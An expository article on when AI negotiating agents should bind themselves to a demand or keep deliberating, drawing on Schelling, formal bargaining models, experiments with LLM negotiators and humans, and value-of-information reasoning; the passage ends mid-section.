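# When an AI negotiator should delay commitment to keep thinking

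## Commitment in bargaining and the case for thinking longer

An AI negotiator is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or a firm. It makes offers, weighs the offers it receives and in some cases closes a deal without asking anyone. Many recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, and take their goals and limits from written instructions called a prompt. An AI negotiator has to decide what terms to hold out for and when to stop thinking and commit. Economists have studied the second problem since the 1950s, mostly with people, firms and governments in mind. Their central result is that the party that gives up its freedom first sometimes gets most of the money.

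### Dividing 100

Suppose a supplier can make a machine part for 300 and a buyer can earn 400 by using it. Any price between 300 and 400 leaves both better off than no sale. The *surplus*, which is the parties' combined gain from agreeing, is 100. A price of 350 splits it evenly, while 380 gives the supplier 80 and the buyer 20. A party's *disagreement payoff* is what it gets if the two don't reach a deal, here zero for both. If a second supplier were willing to sell to the buyer at 370, the buyer's disagreement payoff would be 30, and the surplus to bargain over with the first supplier would shrink to 70. An *impasse* is a failure to agree even though some price would have suited both sides.

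Now suppose each firm sends an AI agent. A *commitment* is a step that either prevents a party from acting otherwise later or leaves it worse off if it does. The buyer's agent can commit in two ways. It can accept a price of 380, which commits it to a deal and ends the bargaining. This is a *binding acceptance*. Or, while the bargaining is still open, it can bind itself to refuse any deal that leaves its firm less than 80, which rules out every price above 320. This is a *binding demand*. A binding demand restricts only the buyer's side, so the seller's side still decides whether there is a deal.

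A *precommitment* is a commitment made before bargaining starts or before the other side has moved. An *irrevocable* commitment cannot be undone, while a *revocable* one can be undone at a penalty. An agent that has not bound itself is *flexible* and can still accept or propose any deal. Flexibility is useful mainly because it leaves time for *deliberation*, which is any computation or information gathering before the agent acts. The buyer's agent might recheck whether the part is really worth 400, look for that second supplier, or try to work out whether the seller's costs are 300 or 340. If the costs are 340, an agent that has committed to paying no more than 320 has ruled out a deal worth 60.

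### Schelling's argument for tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for early commitment in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He set aside the search for deals that benefit both sides and looked only at how to divide the gains, where more for one side means less for the other. No price within the range both sides would accept is a natural place to stop, because at any such price at least one side would have settled for less rather than walk away, and the other knows it. Each side concedes only because it believes the other will not. Schelling's answer was that, paradoxically, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

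In the example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would still gain from paying $18,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, he would now gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, leaving him $2,000 worse off than if he bought nothing. Any price above $16,000 would leave him worse off, because his gain on the house would be less than $4,000. A forfeit of only $1,000 would bring his true limit down to just $19,000. A seller who sees the $5,000 bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. If the house is worth less than $16,000 to the seller, the seller takes the money and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

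Schelling's conditions for commitment apply to software with little change. First, the commitment has to hold. In the house sale, the seller could find the third party, offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet therefore binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach. Second, the other side has to see and understand the commitment, or the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing.

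A commitment also works only if the other side learns of it before making its own. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final, so whoever says them first wins. He then made the parties bargain by letter, where a pledge binds when it is signed but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may then sign before either letter arrives, in which case there is no sale. Oddly, a party known to be unreachable by message has an advantage, because nothing the other side signs can deter it.

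The simple versions of the argument assume that each side knows the other's true limit. When they do not, Schelling wrote, each first tries to discover the other's limit and disguise its own, and this stage quickly merges with making commitments. Haste is dangerous here because a negotiator may commit to an immovable position that goes beyond what the other side can concede, which Schelling listed among the risks of the tactic. Suppose the seller of the house would not accept less than $17,000. The buyer's bet then prevents a purchase that could have gained the buyer up to $3,000, and asking a few questions beforehand might have avoided that loss.

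### Why going first pays and going first together does not

A small table can show the same logic. Two agents, one for a buyer and one for a seller, divide a surplus of 100. Each either stays flexible or irrevocably commits to demanding 80. Two flexible agents split the surplus evenly, and a flexible agent that meets a binding demand takes what is left. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second.

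| | Seller's agent stays flexible | Seller's agent demands 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Buyer's agent demands 80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If the buyer's agent binds itself first and the seller's agent learns of it, the seller's agent must choose between 20 and nothing. It takes 20, and the buyer's side gets 80 instead of the 50 it would have got if both sides had been patient. Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law to describe how the committed party leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash.

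If both agents bind themselves before either hears of the other's move, neither has that chance. Their demands add up to 160, but there is only 100 to divide, so both get nothing. Either would have done better by giving way and taking 20. Neither agent was necessarily foolish, since demanding 80 works well against a flexible opponent, but both can reason this way. When each agent gains by binding itself first, and both therefore bind with too little thought, they are in a *commitment race*. Schelling saw the danger as a partial remedy, because a party that recognises that both might commit at the same time has a reason to hold back.

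The table also assumes that the surplus is known to be 100. If it is only 60, a binding demand for 80 earns nothing even against the most accommodating opponent. Whether the demand succeeds depends on how much there is to divide and whether the other side has already committed itself, and an agent that deliberates can learn about both.

### Agents that already make deals

Software now makes these choices in ordinary commerce. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more human buyers would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart gave the work to a chatbot from Pactum, whose agents bargain over terms such as payment dates and prices. Pactum's *Campaigns agent* reports agreement from 68% of suppliers at Walmart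 and an average of 35 extra days to pay. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't show whether a different agent would have done better.

Pactum's *Capture savings* describes an agent whose limits customers set in advance, with anything outside them going to a human. Schelling discussed nearly the same arrangement, in which a buyer's board has authorised $16,000 and no more, and cannot meet again for months. That buyer holds a strong position, provided the seller knows all this. A Pactum agent's limit looks weaker as a bargaining device. The commitment is revocable, because a supplier who holds out may reach a person who can change the limit, and a supplier who cannot see the limit has no reason to yield to it.

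In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without asking their owners for approval, and nobody could step in. The larger and more capable of two models got better terms for the same item, earning $2.68 more as a seller and paying $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Schelling's visibility condition may be part of the reason. The other agent can't see a private instruction to be tough, so the instruction doesn't work as a commitment, and a buyer told to start low looks much like any other buyer who starts low. Anthropic did not test this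 explanation.

The largest body of evidence comes from a competition that Michelle Vaccaro of MIT and colleagues report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in a round-robin. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) puts the total at 182,812 negotiations.

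### Accepting too soon and demanding too soon

An agent that stops thinking early can go wrong in two ways. One is to accept a deal too soon. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. Although the prompts gave the agents the payoff formulas, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A loss-making contract is worse than walking away, and Liang and Xu recommend that weaker models check for profit before accepting, which would catch such contracts. Premature acceptance is harder to spot when the deal is merely poor, because an agent that takes 20 out of 100 when another minute's thought would have brought 50 still makes a profit.

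The other error is committing to a demand too soon. Indirect evidence comes from an agent in the competition named "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), and it reached impasse so often that it struggled to claim value for itself. This agent had not formally committed to anything, though, and its opponents may have left more because of its manner than its terms. Dominant agents, however, were especially effective at claiming value across the competition, and Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that aggressive agents sometimes secured strong terms when they reached a deal. This roughly matches the Chicken table, which shows good results against those who give way and nothing in the other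 cases.

Accepting too early produces bad deals, while committing to a demand too early loses deals, so a developer who watches for only one of these errors can easily cause the other. Suppose an agent keeps settling for 20 out of 100, and its developer adds a rule never to take less than 60. The bad deals stop, but the rule is a binding demand, written before anyone knew who the opponent would be. Two copies of the agent will each demand at least 60 of the 100 and never agree. The developer might then respond to the impasses by telling the agent to close a deal whenever it can, and it will go back to taking 20, or even 5.

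A floor set at the agent's own disagreement payoff avoids this problem, because it rules out only deals the agent should refuse anyway. Any higher floor is a gamble on what the other side can and will concede. Even the safe floor depends on getting the disagreement payoff right, which takes some deliberation. The buyer's agent that never looked for the second supplier will set its floor at 0 when it should be 30.

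Thinking longer can also delay agreement, which shrinks the surplus. In Liang and Xu's study, agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the surplus at the discount rates the experiment imposed. Some of the extra rounds were useful, since the strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and captured more of the available surplus before discounting for delay (98.9% against 91.0%). Whether the additional half round was worthwhile depends on how fast the surplus shrinks, which the researchers set in the experiment.

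An agent in the middle of a negotiation can therefore accept the current offer, bind itself to a demand, or keep thinking and stay flexible. If it keeps thinking, the offer may lapse, or the opponent may bind itself first, which could leave the agent with a best option worth 20 out of 100. Suppose the buyer's agent holds an offer of 40, is unsure of the seller's costs, and has not yet heard a binding demand from the seller. Should it commit now or keep thinking?

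## Working out what a binding demand gains and risks

In the Chicken table, a binding demand for 80 earned 80 against a flexible opponent and nothing against another binding demand for 80. In practice, many commitments can be revoked, and a party may not know beforehand whether its own commitment will hold. Both facts affect how much the buyer's agent should expect to gain by binding itself now. Economists have modelled them since the 1980s but disagree about how often two rational parties end up with nothing.

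### Backing down at an unknown price

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, was the first to turn Schelling's argument into a formal game. In the first stage, the two sides announce demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, there is a deal. Otherwise each side chooses, again simultaneously, whether to stick to its demand or back down and accept what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, both get nothing. Backing down carries a cost, such as the votes a politician loses by retreating from a public promise. Each side learns its own cost only after announcing its demand, and must choose whether to stick without knowing the other's cost.

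*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplifies the game's payoffs, which makes its logic easier to follow. The cost of backing down is either zero or larger than the whole surplus, so a party that draws the high cost never backs down. If both sides back down, they split the difference between their positions. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of drawing the high cost, and the buyer's agent demands 50. The seller's agent could also demand 50 and be sure of a deal, but suppose it demands 60. With demands this close together, a side that can back down for free does best to do so, which leaves four cases.

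| Who draws the high cost | Chance | What happens | Seller's side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | Both back down and split the difference | 55 |
| Seller only | 16% | The buyer's side backs down | 60 |
| Buyer only | 16% | The seller's side backs down | 50 |
| Both | 4% | Impasse | 0 |

The seller's side averages 52.8, which beats a guaranteed 50. But the buyer's agent can make the same calculation. If both demand 60, each side averages 48. Both would prefer to return to 50 each, but if only one agent lowers its demand to 50, its side averages 43.2. Demanding more than 60 doesn't help either, provided both expect the side with the higher demand to back down. So two agents that understand the game perfectly can still choose incompatible demands, and 4% of the time they lose a surplus that both knew existed.

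Dutta proved that something like this happens throughout the all-or-nothing version. If the chance of a high cost is q, there is always an equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own) where the parties reach impasse with probability q². When q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

The two sides can reach an impasse even when both learn each other's cost of backing down before either has to decide, which Dutta thinks is the normal situation in political disputes. For example, the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill when nobody knew which way public opinion would swing. It swung heavily towards Hazare, so retreating would have lost him credibility with a huge following. The government had less to lose and gave way. If both sides had had equally large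 and committed followings, neither could easily have retreated.

### Known costs that grow with the concession

In the all-or-nothing version, a party with a high cost of backing down loses as much by retreating by 1 as by 50. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) assumes instead that the cost grows with the size of the concession and that both sides know the costs from the start. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which the parties reach a deal because each side can work out who would yield to which demands and has no reason to ask for more than it can get. A party's share rises with its marginal cost of backing down, the cost of conceding a little more. As in Schelling's paradox, the party that finds retreat most painful gets the most.

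A simple model in Dutta (2012), *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, shows how a greedy demand can backfire. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and backing down costs each side 1 for every 1 it concedes from its original demand. The seller's agent demands 90 and the buyer's agent demands 30, which together is 20 too much. If the buyer's side backs down, it gets 10 but loses 20 for conceding, which is worse than walking away with nothing, so it holds firm. If the seller's side backs down, it gets 70 and loses 20, which is much better than nothing, so it concedes. By demanding 90, the seller's agent made conceding worse for the buyer's side than no deal, and so had to back down itself. A buyer's agent that anticipated this could have demanded anything up to almost 55 and got it.

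A demand for 60 is much harder to exploit. The buyer's agent would have to demand more than 80 before retreating became worse for it than impasse, and by then retreating would be worse than impasse for the seller's side too.

In this example, each side's share in equilibrium can be anything from 33 to 67. If conceding costs both sides 4 per unit, the range narrows to between 44 and 56. If it costs the seller's side 4 and the buyer's side 1, the seller's side gets between 67 and 83.

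Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets the parties try again after a failed round. As before, a less aggressive demand gives the opponent more room to back down, which weakens the opponent's commitment. The parties always end up dividing the whole surplus, but they may first waste some rounds on extreme demands that gradually soften. Dutta models parties who know each other well as never persisting with a plan when another would suit both better, and these parties agree at once. As the costs of conceding become very high, only one division remains possible for them, and it depends on the ratio of the two sides' costs and on how patient each side is.

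To make an AI agent's demands credible, a designer can use either a hard floor in the agent's code or a penalty proportional to what the agent concedes. Two hard floors that overlap by 1 destroy the surplus as surely as two that overlap by 60. A proportional penalty lets both sides back down when their demands conflict only slightly. Like the bet in Schelling's house sale, the penalty helps only if the other side can see it.

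### Attempts that succeed only some of the time

Impasse becomes far more common when parties cannot back down. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) studies negotiators who can bind themselves irrevocably at a small cost. In two equilibria, one side takes everything and the other always gives way, but the parties need some way of knowing which side will give way, such as authority.

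Without it, each side commits at random, and usually both do. Suppose binding oneself costs 1 and two flexible sides split 100 evenly. A commitment to take everything gains an extra 50 if the other side is flexible and otherwise wastes the 1. Committing is therefore worthwhile as long as the other side is flexible more than 2% of the time. If each side commits 98% of the time, 96% of negotiations end in impasse.

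In a 2008 article, the same economists assumed that attempts to commit can fail. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a party whose attempt fails is flexible again. As long as an attempt reduces a party's payoff only slightly, both sides try to commit to demanding the entire surplus, and they end in conflict with probability q².

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains why nobody makes a moderate demand such as 80. A flexible party already gets 50 from another flexible party, so it never makes sense to commit to 50 or less. Both sides can therefore expect any binding demand they meet to be for more than half. Instead of demanding 80, a party could gamble by demanding 100 four times in five and otherwise staying flexible. Against a flexible opponent, demanding 80 earns 80, while the gamble averages 90. Against a committed opponent, demanding 80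 always earns nothing, while a party that gambles sometimes stays flexible and gets whatever the opponent has left. The gamble is better in both cases, so the only sensible choices are to stay flexible or demand everything.

An example with q at 0.8 shows how bad the outcome is. It assumes that the cost of an attempt is negligible and that a successful demand against a flexible side takes the full 100. The table gives one side's payoff.

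| | Other side waits | Other side attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | 50 | 10 |
| **This side attempts** | 90 | 18 |

An agent that attempts to commit against a waiting opponent succeeds 80% of the time and takes 100. Otherwise the two split evenly and get 50 each, so the agent averages 90. An agent that waits while its opponent attempts gets 50 if the attempt fails and nothing if it succeeds, an average of 10. If both attempt, there is a 64% chance that both succeed and get nothing, a 16% chance that only the agent succeeds and takes 100, a 16% chance that only the opponent succeeds and the agent gets nothing, and a 4% chance that both fail and split evenly. The agent then averages 18. Attempting is better whatever the opponent does, so both sides attempt and average 18 each, though they would have had 50 each if both had waited.

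In Chicken, an agent does better by giving way to a committed opponent. Here it gains nothing by holding back, because it has to choose before it knows whether the other side's attempt to commit has worked. If that attempt were certain to work, the agent's own attempt would achieve nothing, and the small penalty for attempting would make waiting better. But a 20% chance that the other side's attempt fails is enough to make attempting worthwhile.

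When both sides attempt to commit, each averages 50 × (1 − q²), so both do worse as commitments become more reliable. The average is 48 when q is 0.2, the same as in the example of Crawford's game, and less than 5 when q is 0.95.

Dutta (2011) objects to Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption that an attempt to commit has the same chance of success whether it demands 60 or 100. If parties choose whether to back down, and their costs of doing so can take any value from zero to more than the surplus, a larger demand makes it harder for the opponent to concede. The opponent's commitment is therefore more likely to hold, which is a reason to ask for less. Under these assumptions, and if each side observes the costs slightly imprecisely, demanding everything is never an equilibrium. If both sides also face the same uncertain cost, impasse never happens.

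Which model fits an AI agent depends on what makes its commitment hold. Suppose a human manager can override the agent's limit. If the manager is unreachable 80% of the time, whatever the other side wants, the fixed probability is about right. If the manager is reachable but more willing to override the limit for a small concession than for a large one, Dutta's version is closer, and the agent should expect an extreme demand to make the opponent less willing to concede.

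Commitments can be useful even if they almost never hold. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* discusses the Greek government's "red lines" in its 2015 debt negotiations. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras insisted there was no chance of backing down on pensions and labour rules. In July, he signed a preliminary deal that broke almost all of the red lines in return for an 86 billion euro rescue.

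In Tatur's model, an opening position can improve the final deal even if it rarely binds, because parties who both compromise meet somewhere between their opening positions. This may explain why Greece made its announcements even though most observers expected it to give way eventually. Parties in the model open with slightly incompatible demands and almost always compromise. As their commitments become very weak, the outcome depends on how likely each side's commitment is to hold relative to the other's, so a side whose red lines hold 3% of the time has an edge over one whose red lines hold 1% of the time.

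With three or more parties, the voting rule also affects what a binding demand gains and risks. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* covers groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some threshold, though each declaration binds only with a given probability. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of the surplus, but under majority rule every equilibrium is efficient, plausibly because the others can leave out a member who demands too much.

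### Adding the cost of a collision

In the example with q at 0.8, attempting a commitment beats waiting even against an opponent that is also attempting one. This result assumes that colliding with the other side's successful commitment is no worse than waiting while it succeeds, because the agent gets nothing either way. In practice, a collision is often worse. A buyer and a supplier that have both publicly refused to move may lose the sale and damage every other contract between them, while a buyer that quietly accepted bad terms would have kept the relationship.

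It is easy to extend the model to include such a loss. Let L be the loss that each side suffers when two commitments collide, as a share of the surplus, and let p be the chance that the other side attempts to commit. The chance that the other side is actually committed is then p × q. An agent's own attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds, since a failed attempt leaves it where waiting would have. If it succeeds, there are two possibilities:

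- The other side is flexible, with probability 1 − pq. The agent gets the whole surplus instead of half, a gain of 1/2.
- The other side is committed, with probability pq. The agent loses L, whereas by waiting it would have got 0.

Attempting is better when (1 − pq)/2 is larger than pqL. Rearranged, waiting is better when

p × q × (1 + 2L) > 1.

With no collision loss, the left side can never exceed 1, so the agent should always attempt, as in the original model. If q is 0.8 and the collision loss is half the surplus, waiting is better when the other side is more than 62.5% likely to attempt.

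In this condition, q is the reliability of the other side's commitment. The agent's own reliability affects how much it stands to gain or lose by trying to commit, but not whether it should try, as long as the attempt itself carries no penalty. An agent that can bind itself very reliably therefore has no special reason to do so against an opponent that is probably committed already.

Larger collision losses can help both sides by making them attempt to commit less often. Suppose two identical agents play with q at 0.8. If each side loses 10 in a collision, both still attempt every time, and their average payoff is 11.6, down from 18 when collisions carry no loss. If each side loses 50, always attempting is no longer an equilibrium, but each side attempting 62.5% of the time is. Collisions then happen in 25% of negotiations rather than 64%, and each side averages 25.

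Waiting also looks better against opponents who ask for less than everything. With the binding demands for 80 in the Chicken table, an agent whose commitment is sure to hold gains 30 by committing if the other side is flexible, because it gets 80 rather than 50. It loses 20 if the other side is committed, because it could have waited and accepted the remaining 20. Committing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side is committed is below 60%. If the agent also loses 50 in a collision, that chance has to be below 30%.

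These thresholds are only as good as the estimate of p. An agent that has watched 200 similar sellers and seen 20 of them bind themselves can use the formula with some confidence. But if the opponent is unfamiliar, the agent has little more than a guess, and the formula doesn't help much when that guess is close to the threshold.

### When this year's deal becomes next year's starting point

So far the parties have divided a surplus only once. A buyer and a supplier who renew their contract every year start each negotiation from the previous year's terms. Pei analysed this case, with a new surplus to divide each period. If both sides stay flexible, they repeat the last division. If one binds itself and the other stays flexible, the committed side gets its demand and the resulting division becomes the new status quo. If both bind themselves to demands that clash, they get nothing that period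 and the status quo doesn't change.

Suppose the status quo is 50 each and the supplier's agent binds itself to demanding all 100. If the buyer's agent stays flexible, it gets nothing this year and starts next year from a status quo of zero. If it binds itself to 50, the demands clash and it still gets nothing this year, but next year's talks start from 50. The buyer's agent bears the small cost of committing and protects its position in every later year.

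The protection can be worth a lot. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a payoff keeps 90% of its value for each year it is delayed. If the bad precedent lasts, giving up 50 in every future year is equivalent to losing 450 today, nine times what is at stake in the current year.

Pei proved that when both sides are patient and give up little to commit, there are equilibria in which both bind themselves to demanding exactly half in almost every period. The result depends on today's deal affecting the next period's status quo. If the status quo moves for reasons the parties can't influence, they again either demand everything or stay flexible.

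In the fair equilibrium, each side usually binds itself to demanding half the surplus, but must occasionally demand all of it and occasionally stay flexible. If both sides were certain to bind themselves to half, either could save the cost of committing by staying flexible, and the other would then have a reason to demand everything. Both departures from half become rarer as the parties become more patient and the cost of committing falls.

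The theorem shows that fair equilibria exist, but not that two agents will find one. It also assumes that a party values each extra unit a little less than the one before. The safest lesson for the designer of a purchasing agent is probably that an agent will undervalue a firm refusal if it scores each annual renewal as a separate negotiation, because it ignores the precedent. This doesn't apply to a one-off sale, where there is no precedent to protect.

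### What people do with the power to commit

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested some of these predictions on 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each pair, a proposer suggested how to split 12 euros, and a responder set the smallest amount they would accept. If the two failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was 10 euros. Students kept the same role for 16 rounds and had a new partner in each round.

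The game had three versions. In the first, the ultimatum version, nobody could commit, and the proposer had to make an offer without seeing the responder's minimum. In the second, the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. In the third, both sides announced binding minimums at the same time, before the proposer made an offer. All commitments were irrevocable and certain to hold.

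If everyone cared only about money, a responder who could commit alone would demand 10 of the 12 euros and leave the proposer with the 2 it would get anyway. No responder did this. Binding minimums averaged about 6.4 euros across the two versions with commitment, and most were close to an even split. Students were less restrained in the ultimatum version, where the proposer has the advantage, and about 80% of experienced proposers' offers kept more than half for themselves. When responders had the equivalent advantage, about 80% of their later commitments were for 5 or 6 euros.

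The version in which both sides could commit is the closest to a commitment race. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing, because they could wait to see the responder's demand and offer exactly that, but they committed anyway. By the later rounds, almost everyone in both roles had settled on 5 or 6 euros, and clashes had practically vanished. The model with failed attempts would imply many more clashes, but these students had 16 rounds to learn what others did and knew that every commitment would hold.

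Commitment mostly created value rather than moving it between the sides. By the final round, responders who could commit earned about 2.3 euros more than responders in the ultimatum version, and proposers earned about the same as before. The extra earnings came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only responders could commit and 26 points more likely when both could.

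Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations for why responders asked for so little, and favour two, reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities. To illustrate reciprocity, suppose a proposer resents any demand for more than half, so that under such a demand each euro going to the responder feels like losing two thirds of a euro. If the responder makes a binding demand for 7 euros, the proposer could keep 5 but would feel a loss of about 4.7, so it prefers the 2 euros from impasse. A demand for 6 causes no resentment and the proposer accepts it, so a responder who expects these reactions demands no more than 6.

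The rate of agreement may also have been high because a proposer who can see a binding minimum knows exactly which offers will fail, whereas a proposer in the ultimatum version has to guess. If so, part of the benefit came from revealing information, and an honest statement of the minimum might have worked nearly as well if proposers had believed it.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *That's my final offer! Bargaining behavior with costly delay and credible commitment*, Swope, Cadigan and Schmitt (2014) let proposers commit to an offer in games where delay was costly. Commitment could raise the proposer's payoff, especially when one proposer faced many responders who might each hold out for a better price. But it may also have led to more failed agreements and a smaller total gain. Swope and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that some responders are strategic and hold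 out only when they stand to gain, while others are sincere and refuse anything below a personal minimum, regardless of the consequences.

The results may differ from those in Jena because of who had the power to commit. In Jena, commitment strengthened the weaker side and pulled demands towards an even split. Swope and colleagues gave that power to the side that was already making the offers. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments were quite different.

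People also don't seem to adjust their commitments for risk as carefully as the theory requires. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong in which responders chose both the minimum they would accept and the cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make the minimum credible. Yet responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to, even though they should have used that knowledge to judge how likely the two commitments were to conflict. An AI agent could do better by checking what the other side has committed to.

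An older experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, which Chlaß and Miettinen also summarise, is closer to the case of a firm that sends an AI agent. Participants bargained through delegates, and the other side could see how those delegates were paid. Whichever party sent such a delegate benefited. However, only one side could send a delegate at a time, so the experiment never tested two delegates against each other.

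Even an agent that is sure it can bind itself first has to consider that a human opponent may reject its demand. The simple models assume that a flexible opponent will accept whatever is left, but Chlaß and Miettinen note that in earlier ultimatum experiments people were very likely to reject offers of 20% or less. An agent that demands 80 needs the opponent to accept more than 62.5% of the time to beat an even split of 50. If the opponent rejects half the time, the demand earns an average of 40, and the agent would have done better to stay flexible even with no risk of a collision.

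## Working out what more thinking is worth

An agent that could bind itself first still has to choose a price, and the right price depends on things it may not know yet, such as the seller's cost. In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected improvement from learning something before deciding. The idea comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to LLM agents that can ask a person for more detail before committing to an action.

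### A seller whose cost is 20 or 60

Suppose a good is worth 100 to the buyer. The seller's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 60, and the seller accepts any price that covers it. If the buyer's agent commits to paying 20, it gains 80 from a low-cost seller and nothing from a high-cost one. If it commits to paying 60, it always gets the good and gains 40. A price in between is worse than either, because the agent overpays a low-cost seller and still gets nothing from a high-cost one.

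| What the buyer's agent does | Gain if cost is 20 | Gain if cost is 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds now to 20 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Binds now to 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Learns the cost, then binds | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Learns the cost, but ends in an even split | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Learning the cost is worth 20 to an agent that can still commit afterwards. If it loses that ability by waiting and the two sides split the surplus evenly, it averages 30, the same as from an even split without learning the cost.

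Let r be the chance that the agent can still bind itself once it knows the cost. Waiting is then worth 60r + 30(1 − r), which is more than 40 when r is above 1/3. If the delay also cuts every payoff by 10%, r has to be above about 0.48. An agent that loses the chance could also get nothing, because the seller has sold to someone else or has bound itself to a price of 100. In that case waiting is worth only 60r, and r has to be above 2/3 even without discounting.

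The same calculation works for other numbers. If binding now is worth N, binding after learning is worth K, losing the chance to bind is worth L, and d is the discount factor for the delay, waiting is better when

r > (N/d − L) / (K − L).

Delaying commitment has some value even for an agent that plans no investigation, because the seller may accidentally reveal its cost or a second supplier may appear.

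The example favors thinking, though, because information about the cost is worth most when the odds are even. Suppose the agent is already 90% sure that the cost is 20. Binding to 20 now is worth 72. Learning the cost first is worth 76 if the agent can still bind afterward, but only 38 if it can't and the two sides split evenly. The agent should then wait only if it is more than 89% likely to keep the ability to bind.

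Real research is also sometimes wrong. Suppose, at even odds again, that the agent's research identifies the cost correctly 80% of the time. Binding to the price that fits the finding is then worth 52 on average, so the research is worth 12 instead of 20, and the threshold rises from 33% to 45%.

### When to stop

An AI negotiator should keep thinking while the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the expected loss from delay. That loss includes the computing bill, the shrinking surplus and the chance of losing the ability to make a binding commitment. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a more exact version, taken from Russell and Wefald's 1991 work. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should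 act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states the same rule for LLMs.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes an LLM that could pay to inspect up to 14 candidates before picking one. It found the best one, worth 93.29, within a few inspections, but went on to inspect all 14. The inspections cost 134, leaving it with a net loss of 40.71. After training, the model picked the same candidate but stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, for a net gain of 66.29. This is a single pair of runs, but it shows how an agent can make the right choice and still lose money by thinking too long.

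An agent usually can't follow the rule exactly. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is an intractable problem, so an agent that tried to solve it could easily do worse than one that never considered the question. The usual shortcut is to look one step ahead and stop if the next computation isn't worth the time and resources it would use.

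This shortcut can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the buyer's agent that is 90% sure the cost is 20 can run quick checks that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If one check points to a cost of 60, the agent's confidence in 20 falls to 69%. Binding to 20 is still worth 55, against 40 for binding to 60, so no single check can change the decision, and under the one-step rule the agent stops. But if two checks both point to 60, its confidence in 20 falls to 36% and it should switch. This happens 10% of the time, and switching then gains 11.2, so the pair of checks is worth about 1.1 even though the first alone is worth nothing.

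### When the other side is computing too

The seller's cost in the example is fixed but unknown. But if the seller also has an agent with limited time to compute, what the buyer's agent should think about depends on what the seller's agent is thinking about. Larson and Sandholm analysed this problem in *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000) by treating each computation as a move in the game.

In one example, two delivery companies each have vans and parcels. They can plan their routes separately, or pool everything and plan together, which may save mileage. Finding the best routes would take longer than the time available, so each company runs an algorithm that always has a usable plan and improves it the longer it runs. At every time step, each company works on one of three problems: its own routes, the other company's routes or the joint routes. At a deadline both stop, and one makes a take-it-or-leave-it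 offer to pool. If the other rejects it, each company uses its own plan, so the value of that plan is its disagreement payoff.

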